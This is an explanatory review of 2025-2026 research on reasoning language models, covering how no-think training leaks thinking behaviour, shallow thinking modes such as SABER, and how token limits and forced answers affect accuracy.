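Steering alone recovered about 70% of the gap between the two modes in all three models, and 92% to 110% of the best improvement from training. As a control, Liu and Honavar built another direction from the clean solutions that follow a thinking block. Steering Qwen3-8B along this direction halved its replies to 2,057 tokens and slightly lowered its accuracy, to 15.9%. The improvement came from the exploratory reasoning rather than a tidier solution style.

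The table also shows that the trained Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate than the steered one and used about a third fewer tokens. So even if it was borrowing from thinking mode, training had taught it to reason more concisely. Liu and Honavar acknowledge this, and say that only a comparison with thinking mode at a range of token limits could show whether such a model had become better overall.

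### The leakage ratio

Steering shows that leakage can produce the gain, but a trained model might have reached the same score in another way. To find out, Liu and Honavar measured how far training had moved each model along v, and subtracted exactly that amount while the trained model wrote. They call this counter-steering. The leakage ratio is the share of the improvement that disappears:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{counter-steered accuracy}}{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

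For example, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B from 17.8% to 47.2%, and counter-steering lowered it to 34.9%. The model lost 12.3 of the 29.4 points it had gained, or 42%. Across the nine trained versions that had both improved and moved towards thinking mode, this share ranged from 42% to 79%.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean more leakage. The 79% ratio comes from a self-distilled Qwen3-8B that lost 12.1 points under counter-steering, almost the same as in the example above. Its ratio is higher because it had gained only 15.3 points.

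Counter-steering might also lower accuracy just by damaging the model. It did make the models repeat themselves more often, and in the self-distilled Qwen3-8B the share of answers stuck in repetition rose from 4.8% to 28.2%. In one of several checks, Liu and Honavar counted only answers that ended normally, and 91% of the accuracy loss remained. The repetition also occurred mostly on questions where the original model had repeated itself, as one would expect if the intervention was undoing the training.

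Two versions of MiniCPM provide a stronger check. Training had moved them away from thinking mode and lowered their accuracy from 18.0% to 16.2% in one and 6.8% in the other. Undoing that movement by adding v raised their accuracy to 17.9% and 8.5%. If the intervention were only damaging the models, accuracy should have fallen whether v was added or subtracted. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect on any model, but this is weak evidence for the Qwen models, because training had moved them so little along that direction that there was almost nothing to subtract.

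Given these checks, damage probably doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy, but Liu and Honavar accept that it explains some, which would make the ratio too high. The ratio could also be too low, because a single direction may not capture every form of leakage. After counter-steering, the Qwen3-8B in the example still wrote 6,991 tokens per answer, well above its original 4,268.

### Why reinforcement learning produces leakage

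In October 2026, a different team from the one that tested QwQ-32B reached a similar conclusion with a different intervention. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in no-think mode. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its replies grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200 and its use of reflection words rose from 1.3 per reply to 13.0.

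Zhu and colleagues ran the original and trained models on the same text and swapped part of their activations at every token, rather than adding or subtracting a fixed amount. They swapped only the values along eight directions at each layer, chosen because they separate the two modes. Giving the trained model the original's values removed 75% of its gain, and the reverse swap gave the original model 50% of the gain. Swapping along eight random directions removed none of it. These percentages are rough because they are based on only two answers per problem.

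Swapping a single direction removed 22%, compared with the 42% to 52% that Liu and Honavar found for reinforcement learning. The two directions differ, however, because Liu and Honavar compared different texts that a model had written in each mode, so their direction also reflects the content of those texts. Zhu and colleagues fed the same text through the model under both prompts, which isolates the effect of the prompt.

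They multiplied the change that training made to Qwen3-8B's weights by up to three and tested the resulting models with thinking off. Accuracy rose as high as 72%, still below the original model's 74% with thinking on. At triple strength, 51% of the replies contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 no-think replies. The modified models put it near the end of the output, where it would come in thinking mode.

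The empty thinking block that signals thinking is off affects the model through attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues identified the 5% of attention heads, the small units that make up this mechanism, that attend most to the empty block, and cut off their access to it. This moved Qwen3-8B's activations 78% of the way to thinking mode, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads. Much of the shift caused by reinforcement learning passed through the same heads, so this training seems to weaken the empty block's effect.

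These models' reward depended only on the final answer, without AutoThink's bonus for an empty thinking block. Among answers to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking mode slightly more than the wrong ones, and GRPO reinforces whatever the correct answers have in common. A single update computed from these rewards moved the model towards thinking mode. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the answers, the update moved the model slightly away from thinking mode.

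### Separate weights for each mode

If both modes share the same weights, training one can easily affect the other. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026), from the same group as *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tries to prevent this by changing the model's architecture. In every layer, it duplicates the feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately after attention. One copy handles thinking and the other no-think, and the user's choice of mode determines which one runs for the whole output. The two modes share the rest of the model, including attention.

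They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with both this design and their earlier two-stage recipe. On AIME 2024 with thinking off, the new design reduced replies from 8,665 tokens to 4,101 and reflection words from 6.01 per answer to 0.35, while accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. On MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU-STEM, replies were 32% to 71% shorter and accuracy stayed within one point. Reducing leakage therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy. It did on MMLU-STEM with the earlier recipe, but that result came from a different model trained on different data.

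Some leakage remained, and the amount depended on the starting model. Answers on AIME averaged 0.02 reflection words when the researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.39 when they started from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. They suspect that the shared attention retains behavior learned in earlier reasoning training. This would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that attention heads carry the mode signal, but neither study tested the connection directly.

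### What a no-think score measures

A no-think score measures how often a model is right when its thinking block is empty and its reply can be as long as the test allows. The score is useful for deciding whether to turn thinking off, provided the number of tokens used is reported with it. For agents, the number of steps matters too, because they may take more steps when thinking is off.

Comparisons between models can be badly misleading without token counts, even when the models have no thinking mode. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, notes that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, marketed as a non-thinking model, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the original Qwen3-4B with thinking off. It did so by writing thousands of tokens of hesitation and partial attempts. In the *Path-Lock Expert* tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 9,932 tokens per AIME problem, not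 far below the 11,596 that Wang and colleagues had measured for the original Qwen3-4B with thinking on.

The score also doesn't measure what a model knows or can work out without writing anything down. That requires a test in which the model can't write out any reasoning before it answers. *S1Arena-MM* does this by reading the probability of each answer option immediately after the thinking block closes, before the model writes any of its reply. The method works only when the possible answers are fixed in advance, so it can't replace the usual scoring on most mathematics benchmarks.

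A higher no-think score after training is evidence that the model became more accurate in that mode, but not that it became better at answering directly or gained a new ability. The relevant comparison is with the original model's thinking mode at the same number of tokens. In both 2026 leakage studies, no-think training left the models less accurate than the original models with thinking on.

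## Shallow thinking: short reasoning that is allowed to finish

Shallow thinking is a compromise between skipping the thinking block and reasoning at full length. A model can shorten its reasoning by writing the same steps in fewer words or by leaving steps out, but leaving steps out is much more likely to reduce accuracy.

### Zero, less and summary thinking

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, compared several depths of thinking in five open reasoning models. They tested more general abilities and left out mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. MMLU-Pro, one of their benchmarks, has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The part of LiveBench they used covers data analysis, language and instruction following. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions about form, such as how a reply must end, and a reply counts as correct only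 if it follows all of them.

Each model first answered with its full reasoning. For zero thinking, the experimenters closed the thinking block immediately after the question. For less thinking, they cut the original reasoning after 10%, 20%, 50%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its length and made the model answer. For summary thinking, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, condense the original reasoning, then put the summary in the tested model's thinking block and let it answer from that.

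Only summary thinking gives the model a short line of reasoning that reaches its end. It saves no tokens, because the model has to write its full reasoning first. The full reasoning averaged about 2,700 tokens for s1.1-32B and 1,400 for QwQ-32B, roughly three to four times the length of their replies. Zero thinking saves all of these tokens. Less thinking would save some of them, but it isn't clear where 10% of the reasoning ends until the model has written all of it.

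Each cell of the table gives the score with full, zero and summary thinking, in that order.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenThinker-7B | 39.0 / 16.0 / 42.7 | 20.8 / 13.2 / 12.5 | 32.7 / 33.3 / 28.1 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 58.1 / 44.4 / 60.4 | 45.5 / 19.4 / 28.2 | 54.2 / 37.3 / 47.9 |
| s1.1-32B | 43.8 / 48.4 / 69.6 | 33.7 / 30.6 / 44.2 | 37.3 / 42.3 / 54.2 |
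| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.6 / 41.2 / 63.1 | 54.0 / 38.9 / 48.6 | 75.6 / 63.2 / 70.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 72.9 / 48.2 / 76.1 | 68.6 / 51.6 / 66.6 | 75.6 / 64.5 / 77.3 |

On MMLU-Pro, four of the five models lost between 14 and 30 points without thinking, and four of the five did better with a summary than with their full reasoning. On LiveBench, however, summaries lowered the score of every model except s1.1-32B. On IFEval, summaries helped two models and hurt three. Zhao, Sui and colleagues write that summary thinking consistently makes the models more helpful, but in their results only s1.1-32B improved on every test of helpfulness.

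The result for s1.1-32B is also the hardest to interpret. With full thinking, the model scored 43.8% on MMLU-Pro, lower than with no thinking and far below the 67.1% of the chat model it was trained from. The summaries contained much less self-reflection than the original reasoning, which the researchers think may explain part of the gain. s1.1-32B may also have often failed to finish or to present its answer in the expected form, which a summary would fix. The smaller gains of the other models may be partly due to GPT-4o, which could have clarified the reasoning while condensing it.

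Thinking depth made little difference in ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades conversations from 1 to 10, skipping thinking changed the scores of four of the five models by 0.2 points or less.

### Instruction following and refusals

Reasoning models often follow instructions less well than the chat models they come from. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 85.4% on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on it, scored 71.9%. Language comprehension also fell, from 43.8% to 33.1%, but data analysis rose from 51.8% to 57.0%. Zhao, Sui and colleagues attribute the decline to thinking that focuses on the content of a request and neglects its form. In one example, the user asked for a reply ending in a particular phrase. The model planned the content well but added a stray "the" to the last sentence.

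Removing thinking made the reasoning models worse on IFEval. The chat model scored 89.8%, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 75.6% with thinking and 63.2% without it. OpenThinker-32B and QwQ-32B also lost 11 to 17 points without thinking. So for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, at least, much of the decline from the chat model's score must come from how training changed the weights, and thinking partly makes up for it.

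Refusals are the one area where zero thinking clearly raised scores. All five models rejected more harmful requests without thinking, whether the requests were plain or disguised to avoid refusal. On the disguised requests, R1-Distill-Llama-70B's rejection rate rose from 28.3% to 89.1% and QwQ-32B's from 10.7% to 59.7%, while summaries changed either rate by at most about three points. When R1-Distill-Llama-70B did think, 79% of its replies were unsafe after unsafe thinking and 43% after safe thinking. The rejection rate on harmful requests doesn't measure whether a model has become better at telling them from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

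In the less-thinking runs, the best cut-off point differed between benchmarks, and full reasoning was generally not the best. But the researchers tried six cut-off points, and the best of six scores will often beat the full run by luck.

Keeping the first sentence of the original reasoning in front of the summary raised the LiveBench scores of all five models by up to three points.

### Starting with "To"

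The first word of a thinking block can have a much larger effect. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared the shortest and longest outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. The 100 shortest averaged 263 tokens, and their reasoning typically began with "To" or "First", while the 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and typically began with "Okay" or "Alright".

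Because the short outputs could have come from easier questions, the researchers tested the opening itself. They wrote "To" at the start of the thinking block, changed nothing else, and let the model continue. They tested this on AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, with eight answers per question. On average, the 7B model used 5.4 times fewer tokens and the 32B model 3.3 times fewer. The 7B model kept 60% of its original accuracy and the 32B model 68%. At the 7B model's rate, a score of 50% would fall to 30%.

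Opening with "To" also changed how the models reasoned. Normally, they plan an approach, try it, check the result and sometimes go back to try something else. After "To", they picked a method and carried it out in order, much as an ordinary chat model does. This is probably because "To" naturally leads into a goal and a method, as in "To find the area, we first…", whereas "Okay" suits someone starting to think aloud. Following a single method in order takes little compute, but it gives the model few chances to detect an early mistake.

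Lin and colleagues then tried to control the reasoning more finely than a single word allows. They collected short and long reasoning for the same questions, found the main direction that separated the two in the model's activations, and steered along it. Stronger steering made the steps more concise. At four steering strengths, the shortened reasoning scored an average of 8 to 11 points higher than ordinary reasoning that was cut off at a similar length and followed by a forced answer. For the same number of tokens, a model does better with short reasoning that it can finish than with the first part of a long chain.

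They also varied the speed within a single output, speeding up on easy passages and slowing down where the model's internal predictions indicated difficulty. This raised accuracy by 1.3% on average and cut tokens by 8.6%. Such a small saving suggests that much of these models' reasoning is hard to shorten safely.

### Four depths in one model

An opening word works only where the developer's training happened to produce both styles. *SABER* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one set of weights to reason in four modes, NoThink, FastThink, CoreThink and DeepThink, which the user selects with a line in the prompt.

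They started from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and used only 2,000 training examples, half mathematics and half programming. They ran the original model on every example and set a target length based on how many thinking tokens it used. If it solved the problem in fewer than 4,096 tokens, the target was 128. If it used between 4,096 and 16,384, the target was 4,096, and above 16,384 there was no limit. Most problems therefore moved down a level, which taught the model to shorten its reasoning. The roughly 40% of problems that the original model got wrong kept their original level or had no limit. Each example also appeared a second time with an empty thinking block.

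Training used GRPO, with a reward made up of four parts:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{ratio}}$$

The model gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for badly formatted output. It loses 0.4 for exceeding the target length. It also loses 0.4 if its thinking is less than 20% or more than 120% as long as the original model's, which stops it from collecting rewards by barely thinking. A correct answer that exceeds its target still earns 0.6, more than a brief wrong one.

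The two length rules can conflict. If the original model used 2,000 tokens on a problem, the target is 128 but the lower bound is 400, so no output satisfies both. This may be why FastThink, the mode with the 128-token target, averages far more than 128 tokens.

The table shows the 7B model's accuracy, with average thinking tokens in brackets. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks, and the logic puzzles come from LiveBench.

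| Mode | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | Logic puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, thinking | 91.4% (3,402) | 91.5% (8,221) | 59.9% (5,021) | 36.4% (5,619) |
| DeepThink | 92.0% (2,351) | 91.9% (6,265) | 65.8% (2,426) | 38.3% (4,401) |
| CoreThink | 91.7% (1,319) | 90.1% (2,820) | 63.0% (1,556) | 32.1% (3,039) |
| FastThink | 90.3% (495) | 86.5% (1,563) | 61.1% (969) | 30.6% (2,166) |
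| NoThink | 89.2% (0) | 85.1% (0) | 58.8% (0) | 26.8% (0) |
| Original model, no thinking | 86.4% (0) | 79.1% (0) | 43.2% (0) | 17.9% (0) |

The middle four rows come from the same weights, so they show the effect of depth without differences in training. On GSM8K, FastThink used about a fifth of DeepThink's tokens and scored 1.7 points lower. On the logic puzzles, it used half the tokens and scored 7.7 points lower.

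CoreThink kept 89% of the improvement from NoThink to DeepThink on GSM8K, 74% on MATH-500, 60% on MBPP and 46% on the logic puzzles. FastThink kept between 21% and 39%. Most of FastThink's high scores therefore come from what the model can do with an empty thinking block, possibly by reasoning in its reply. The researchers don't report the length of those replies. The puzzle figures are less certain because there are only 200 puzzles and the training included no puzzles.

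Training made the 1.5B model more accurate at every thinking depth, though it was still slightly less accurate with short reasoning than with long reasoning. On MATH-500, the original model scored 78.9% with 8,042 tokens. After training, FastThink scored 81.4% with 2,899 tokens, and DeepThink scored 83.2% with 5,353. The researchers suggest that the model improved partly because training stopped it from repeating itself.

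Removing the empty-block examples from training lowered the small model's NoThink score on GSM8K from 78.1% to 58.2%, so a model needs practice at answering without thinking. Keeping problems at their original level instead of moving them down one raised FastThink's average length on MATH-500 from 2,899 tokens to 4,896, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Rewarding brevity can also backfire if training goes on too long. *To Think or Not to Think* tracked Qwen3-4B during training with a reward for short reasoning. At first, the model's reasoning got shorter without losing accuracy. Later, the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers got longer.

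### Asking for three, seven or fifteen steps

A user without access to the weights can ask for a certain number of steps. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested five versions of such a prompt, which asked for only the answer on a single line, three steps or fewer, about seven steps, about fifteen steps, and step-by-step reasoning with no limit. Seven chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 45 questions five times under each version.

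For 31 of the questions, including forecasts of unprecedented events and questions about invented things, the correct choice was "cannot be determined". Accuracy on these fell at every stage, from 77.1% for direct answers to 66.5%, 64.7%, 64.4% and 62.1%. The models chose a definite answer more often when they reasoned. In a pilot question about an international AI treaty, Mistral-7B declined to predict the outcome in two of three direct answers, but in none of its answers with seven or more steps.

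More than two-thirds of the decline came between answering directly and reasoning in three steps, so whether the model reasoned at all mattered more than how long it reasoned. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-14B lost nearly 40 points. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to decline, though their results were inconclusive, while the small Phi-3.5 tended to improve. A model that chose "cannot be determined" every time would have scored 100%, so the test measures caution on unanswerable questions more than skill at reasoning.

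The other 14 questions had definite answers, and accuracy on them stayed at around 82% regardless of the prompt. They were one- and two-digit multiplications and simple probabilities, which leave little for long reasoning to improve.

Bogdan also repeated the analysis using the number of steps the models actually wrote. The estimated effect changed sign, and longer reasoning now seemed to help on the unanswerable questions. But the models had chosen those lengths themselves, so this comparison has the same flaw as comparing long and short outputs in any uncontrolled sample.

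On harder questions with definite answers, the pattern depends on the task. *DynamicMind* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested two small chat models with three prompts. The fast prompt asked for an immediate answer, the normal prompt gave minimal instructions, and the slow prompt asked the model to break the problem down and verify each step. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

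| Task | Fast | Normal | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 22.0% (8) | 82.2% (405) | 81.6% (488) |
| Commonsense questions | 71.8% (7) | 74.1% (11) | 80.8% (369) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.5% (7) | 72.7% (57) | 73.1% (481) |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 72.2% (7) | 76.3% (64) | 80.1% (362) |

In mathematics, the model needed to write out some working, but additional checking did not raise its score. On the other tasks, answering immediately scored close to the best result. Llama-3.1-8B also improved sharply in mathematics, from 15.1% to 65.1%, and the slow prompt added only one more point.

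Choosing which software function to call needs even less reasoning. *Brief Is Better* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small chat model, was right 44% of the time when it answered directly, 64% with 32 tokens of reasoning and 25% with 256. Even when a little reasoning helps a lot, more can lower accuracy.

In all these tests, a model asked for a direct answer may still write out its reasoning first. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to show no working, and they still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the study's 36 models, written reasoning added 2.7 points compared with asking for a direct answer, and 16.0 points compared with forcing it to answer at once. Li and colleagues' fast answers averaged seven or eight tokens, which is too short to include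 any working.

### Which steps disappear

A question from SABER's tests, how many divisors 196 has, shows what a model leaves out as its reasoning gets shorter. In FastThink mode, the model factorised 196 into 2² × 7², applied the formula (2 + 1) × (2 + 1), and answered 9. In CoreThink mode, it also recalled the method and reflected briefly. In DeepThink mode, it also listed and counted all nine divisors. This check would have caught a wrong exponent, but the FastThink answer was already correct.

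Shortening the reasoning without changing its plan seems to do little harm. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning texts that followed the same plan but differed in length. For independently trained reasoning models, the longer version had no advantage on MATH-500, where the shorter one scored half a point higher. The longer version helped slightly in a group of DeepSeek models, by about three points. Shallow thinking therefore mainly risks losing second attempts and checks, which matter when the first approach is likely to fail.

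Shallow thinking works best on grade-school mathematics, simple tool choices and other tasks where a model usually gets the method right the first time. On standard competition mathematics, shortening the reasoning moderately, as CoreThink does, loses little accuracy, but shortening it severely loses most of the benefit of thinking. Shallow thinking works poorly on logic puzzles and on the mix of AIME, GPQA and programming problems where the "To" opening lost a third or more of the original accuracy. The evidence on instruction following is too mixed to support recommending any one depth, since the same summaries helped some models and hurt others.

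Better training has narrowed the accuracy loss on hard problems. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to think concisely. With a limit of 8,000 thinking tokens, this version scored 63.8% on a set of hard problems, against 61.7% for the original. It also led by two points at 16,000 tokens, but the two were level by 32,000. With effectively no limit, the original led by 75.7% to 73.7%.

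## Stopping reasoning at a token limit

Unlike shallow thinking, a token limit can cut reasoning off in the middle of a calculation. The resulting loss in accuracy depends on how many runs the limit interrupts and how often the forced answers are correct.

### Answers from unfinished reasoning

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured both by stopping the reasoning of open models from 2025 at fixed points. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, with four options each, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, with up to ten.

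They first let each model reason until it stopped on its own and saved every token. Then they cut the saved reasoning at a chosen length, closed the thinking block, and had the model compute the probability of each answer letter as the next token. They took the most probable letter as the forced answer. If the reasoning had ended before the cut, they kept the model's own answer.

Two checks support the method. When Carlon and colleagues applied it to finished reasoning, it gave the same letter as the model's own reply in at least 98.3% of cases. They also replaced the partial reasoning with an equally long piece from a different question, which lowered accuracy by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b. The forced answers therefore depend on the model's reasoning about the question, not just on the amount of text.

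The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| Full reasoning | 76.8% |

The first row is not an ordinary no-think score, because the model had to pick a letter without writing any working.

The first 512 tokens added 1.9 points per hundred tokens. The rate fell to 0.7 between 512 and 2,048 tokens, and to 0.1 between 2,048 and 8,192. The late gains are small partly because half of the model's ordinary runs on these questions ended within about 1,100 tokens, so a higher limit changes nothing for most runs. Late reasoning may still help the runs that use it more than these averages suggest.

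Accuracy also rises in a similar way on open-answer mathematics problems. *ThinkBit* limited the reasoning of a small model, the uncompressed Qwen3-1.7B, on MATH-500. The model scored 74.2% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 82.4% with 4,000 and 90.0% with 16,000.

### What a limit costs

Every run under a limit either finishes or gets a forced answer, so overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two groups:

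$$A = s \, a_{\text{finished}} + (1 - s) \, a_{\text{forced}}$$

Here s is the share of runs that finish within the limit, a_finished is the accuracy of those runs, and a_forced is the accuracy of the forced answers in the rest.

Suppose two invented question sets have the same token limit. On the easy set, 95% of runs finish and 96% of those are right. The forced answers from the other 5% are right 70% of the time, so accuracy is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.947. On the hard set, 20% of runs finish and 60% of those are right. The forced answers from the other 80% are right 25% of the time, so accuracy is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.32.

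These two results don't yet show what the limit costs, because the hard set would have a lower score without it too. Removing the limit changes nothing for the runs that had already finished. The others would continue to their natural end and reach some other accuracy, a_later. Subtracting the two totals cancels the finished runs and leaves

$$\text{cost} = (1 - s)(a_{\text{later}} - a_{\text{forced}})$$

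A limit lowers accuracy a lot only if it interrupts many runs and those runs would have done much better had they continued. The next table continues the invented example and adds a third set that the model can hardly solve at any length.

| Invented question set | Runs interrupted | Forced answers right | Right if allowed to finish | Cost of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 5% | 70% | 90% | 1 point |
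| Hard but solvable | 80% | 25% | 55% | 24 points |
| Beyond the model | 95% | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

The middle set is the only one where the limit interrupts many runs and letting them finish would raise accuracy considerably. On the easy set, the limit interrupts almost no runs. On the third set, it interrupts nearly every run, but those runs would have ended in wrong answers anyway.

This ranking depends on the limit being long enough for easy questions. In Nie and colleagues' test on grade-school problems, a limit of 512 tokens interrupted most of the runs. With a limit that tight, accuracy can fall most on easy questions, because most of the interrupted runs would have reached the right answer.

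### Finishing before the deadline

The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. For each question, Carlon and colleagues cut the high-effort run at the length where the low- or medium-effort run had ended, then used the model's probabilities to read an answer from each. The lower setting scored higher in all eight comparisons (two models, two question sets and two lower settings), by 14.5 to 26.3 points. The lead was about the same when the models wrote out their answers instead. On a set of open-ended olympiad mathematics questions, it was 33.5 to 42.0 points, though with only one run per question at each setting.

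The comparison takes place when the lower-effort run has finished and the high-effort run is usually still reasoning, so it does not show that low effort produces better reasoning per token.

A second comparison, with every run cut at 512 tokens, shows how much this matters. The lower settings led there by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Carlon and colleagues sorted the pairs of runs by which of them had finished:

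- Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the lead, the largest positive share in all eight comparisons.
- Pairs in which both runs were still going contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and in none of the comparisons was there a clear difference in accuracy between the two unfinished runs.
- Pairs in which both had finished contributed between −1.5 and 0.1 points.

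At 512 tokens, lower effort scores higher mostly because it finishes more often, which gives it a higher s in the formula. High effort can still be more accurate when allowed to finish. No-think mode leads at 700 tokens in Ma and colleagues' experiment for much the same reason.

Completed lower-effort runs were wrong less often than interrupted high-effort runs, but when they were wrong, the model was often almost certain of its answer. Depending on the comparison, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 20.9% to 36.0% of the completed runs, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the interrupted runs. This matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to check.

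### Telling the model about the limit

Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning, to see whether a warning would help it finish early. The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the announced limit made little difference. When they raised it from 512 tokens to 16,384, the median length on GPQA Diamond went from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Only 1.9% of runs stayed within the tightest limit.

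Carlon and colleagues could identify which limit they had announced from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, with about 94% accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Once the reasoning began, their accuracy in identifying the limit mostly fell to chance. Announcing a limit changed the model's answer accuracy at a fixed cut by only −0.9 to 2.0 points across both question sets, and announcing the true limit was no better than announcing a wrong one.

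A different instruction, which gave no number, did help. It told the model to reason concisely and prioritise having a usable answer early. Carlon and colleagues ran it eight times on each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions. It raised accuracy at the 512-token limit from 59.7% to 63.5% and reduced the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679.

The two terms of the formula show where the 3.8 points came from.

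| At 512 tokens | Finished and right | Forced and right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 18.2% | 41.5% | 59.7% |
| Early-answer instruction | 31.9% | 31.6% | 63.5% |

Many more runs finished with the right answer, but the total number of right answers rose only slightly. Fewer runs were forced to answer, so fewer right answers came from forced runs. Many of the runs that now finished instead of being forced would have been right anyway.

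The instruction also slightly improved the unfinished reasoning. When both runs in a pair were unfinished at 512 tokens, the instructed one was 2.7 points more accurate, even though Carlon and colleagues removed the instruction before reading the answers. So some of the useful reasoning had moved earlier in the text. At 2,048 tokens the overall gain was only 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance.

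### Hard but solvable questions

If the pattern in the invented table holds, reasoning length should matter most for questions of medium difficulty. The results in *To Think or Not to Think* fit this, although the models there chose their own lengths. In three small Qwen3 models, length mattered mainly on questions that a model solved in more than 25% and at most 75% of its attempts.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward that fell as its reasoning got longer, then measured the change in accuracy on each question. Among the questions the original model had solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, a notable fraction improved as the reasoning shrank. This need not contradict the earlier result, because a model trained to be brief can still finish its reasoning, while a token limit cuts off reasoning that would have run longer.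 Some of the improvement may also be chance, because a question that scored low in one set of samples will tend to score higher in the next.

Grouping questions by the model's own success rate has a further weakness, because the difficulty and the result both come from the same model. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, avoided this by ranking questions by how well people did on them. Each of the 160 questions gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. A group of 120 people answered them, and so did gpt-oss-20b at low and high effort.

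| Items | Low effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 160 | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Hardest 52 for people | 53.8% | 69.2% |

On the hardest third, these percentages correspond to 28 right answers for low effort and 36 for high effort. With two options per item, low effort did barely better than guessing. On the other 108 items, low effort was right on 104 and high effort on 102. High effort's whole advantage therefore came from the hard items, which can't be seen from the overall difference of under four points.

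The sample is small, but a gap this large on the hardest third would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Arthur's result is evidence that hard questions need more reasoning, which is why a limit hurts them. It doesn't measure the damage from being cut off, because no program interrupted these runs.

A token limit has little effect on the accuracy of a model that can't make use of more tokens. *ThinkBit* repeated its MATH-500 test with Qwen3-1.7B's weights compressed to about two bits each, which badly damages the model. One compressed version scored 40.4% when stopped at about 1,000 tokens and 45.2% at 16,000, a rise of under five points, compared with almost sixteen for the uncompressed model. The questions were the same, but more of them were now too hard for the model.

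Even on solvable questions, longer reasoning corrects only some of the runs that are going wrong. Carlon and colleagues took partial Qwen reasoning that had led to a wrong answer and compared answering immediately with continuing at length. Immediate answers were right in 20.0% to 30.1% of cases, depending on the condition, and answers after a long continuation were right in 26.5% to 38.2%. Between 35.8% and 55.8% of the continuations ended on the same wrong answer as before. A wrong idea already in the reasoning tends to stay there, which keeps a_later, and therefore the accuracy lost to a limit, lower than one might expect.

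### Which runs are left

Runs on easy questions mostly finish early, so the longer the token limit, the harder the questions whose runs are still unfinished at that point. This survivor selection can mislead in both directions.

On GPQA Diamond, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs and 9.1% of gpt-oss-20b's were still going after 8,192 tokens. Among the runs still going at each limit, accuracy stays flat or fluctuates as the limit grows, even while accuracy over all questions rises. The runs left at each higher limit come from a different and harder set of questions, so their accuracy alone is not evidence that thinking past a few thousand tokens achieves nothing.

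The opposite mistake is to look only at the runs that finished. Two of *ThinkBit*'s compressed models illustrate this. The recalibrated version had its scaling factors adjusted after compression, and the retrained version was then trained further. Unfinished runs counted as wrong, so the second term of the formula is zero.

| Compressed Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 | Runs finished | Accuracy when finished | Overall accuracy |
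| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalibrated | 88.0% | 53.9% | 47.5% |
| Retrained | 69.6% | 61.7% | 43.0% |

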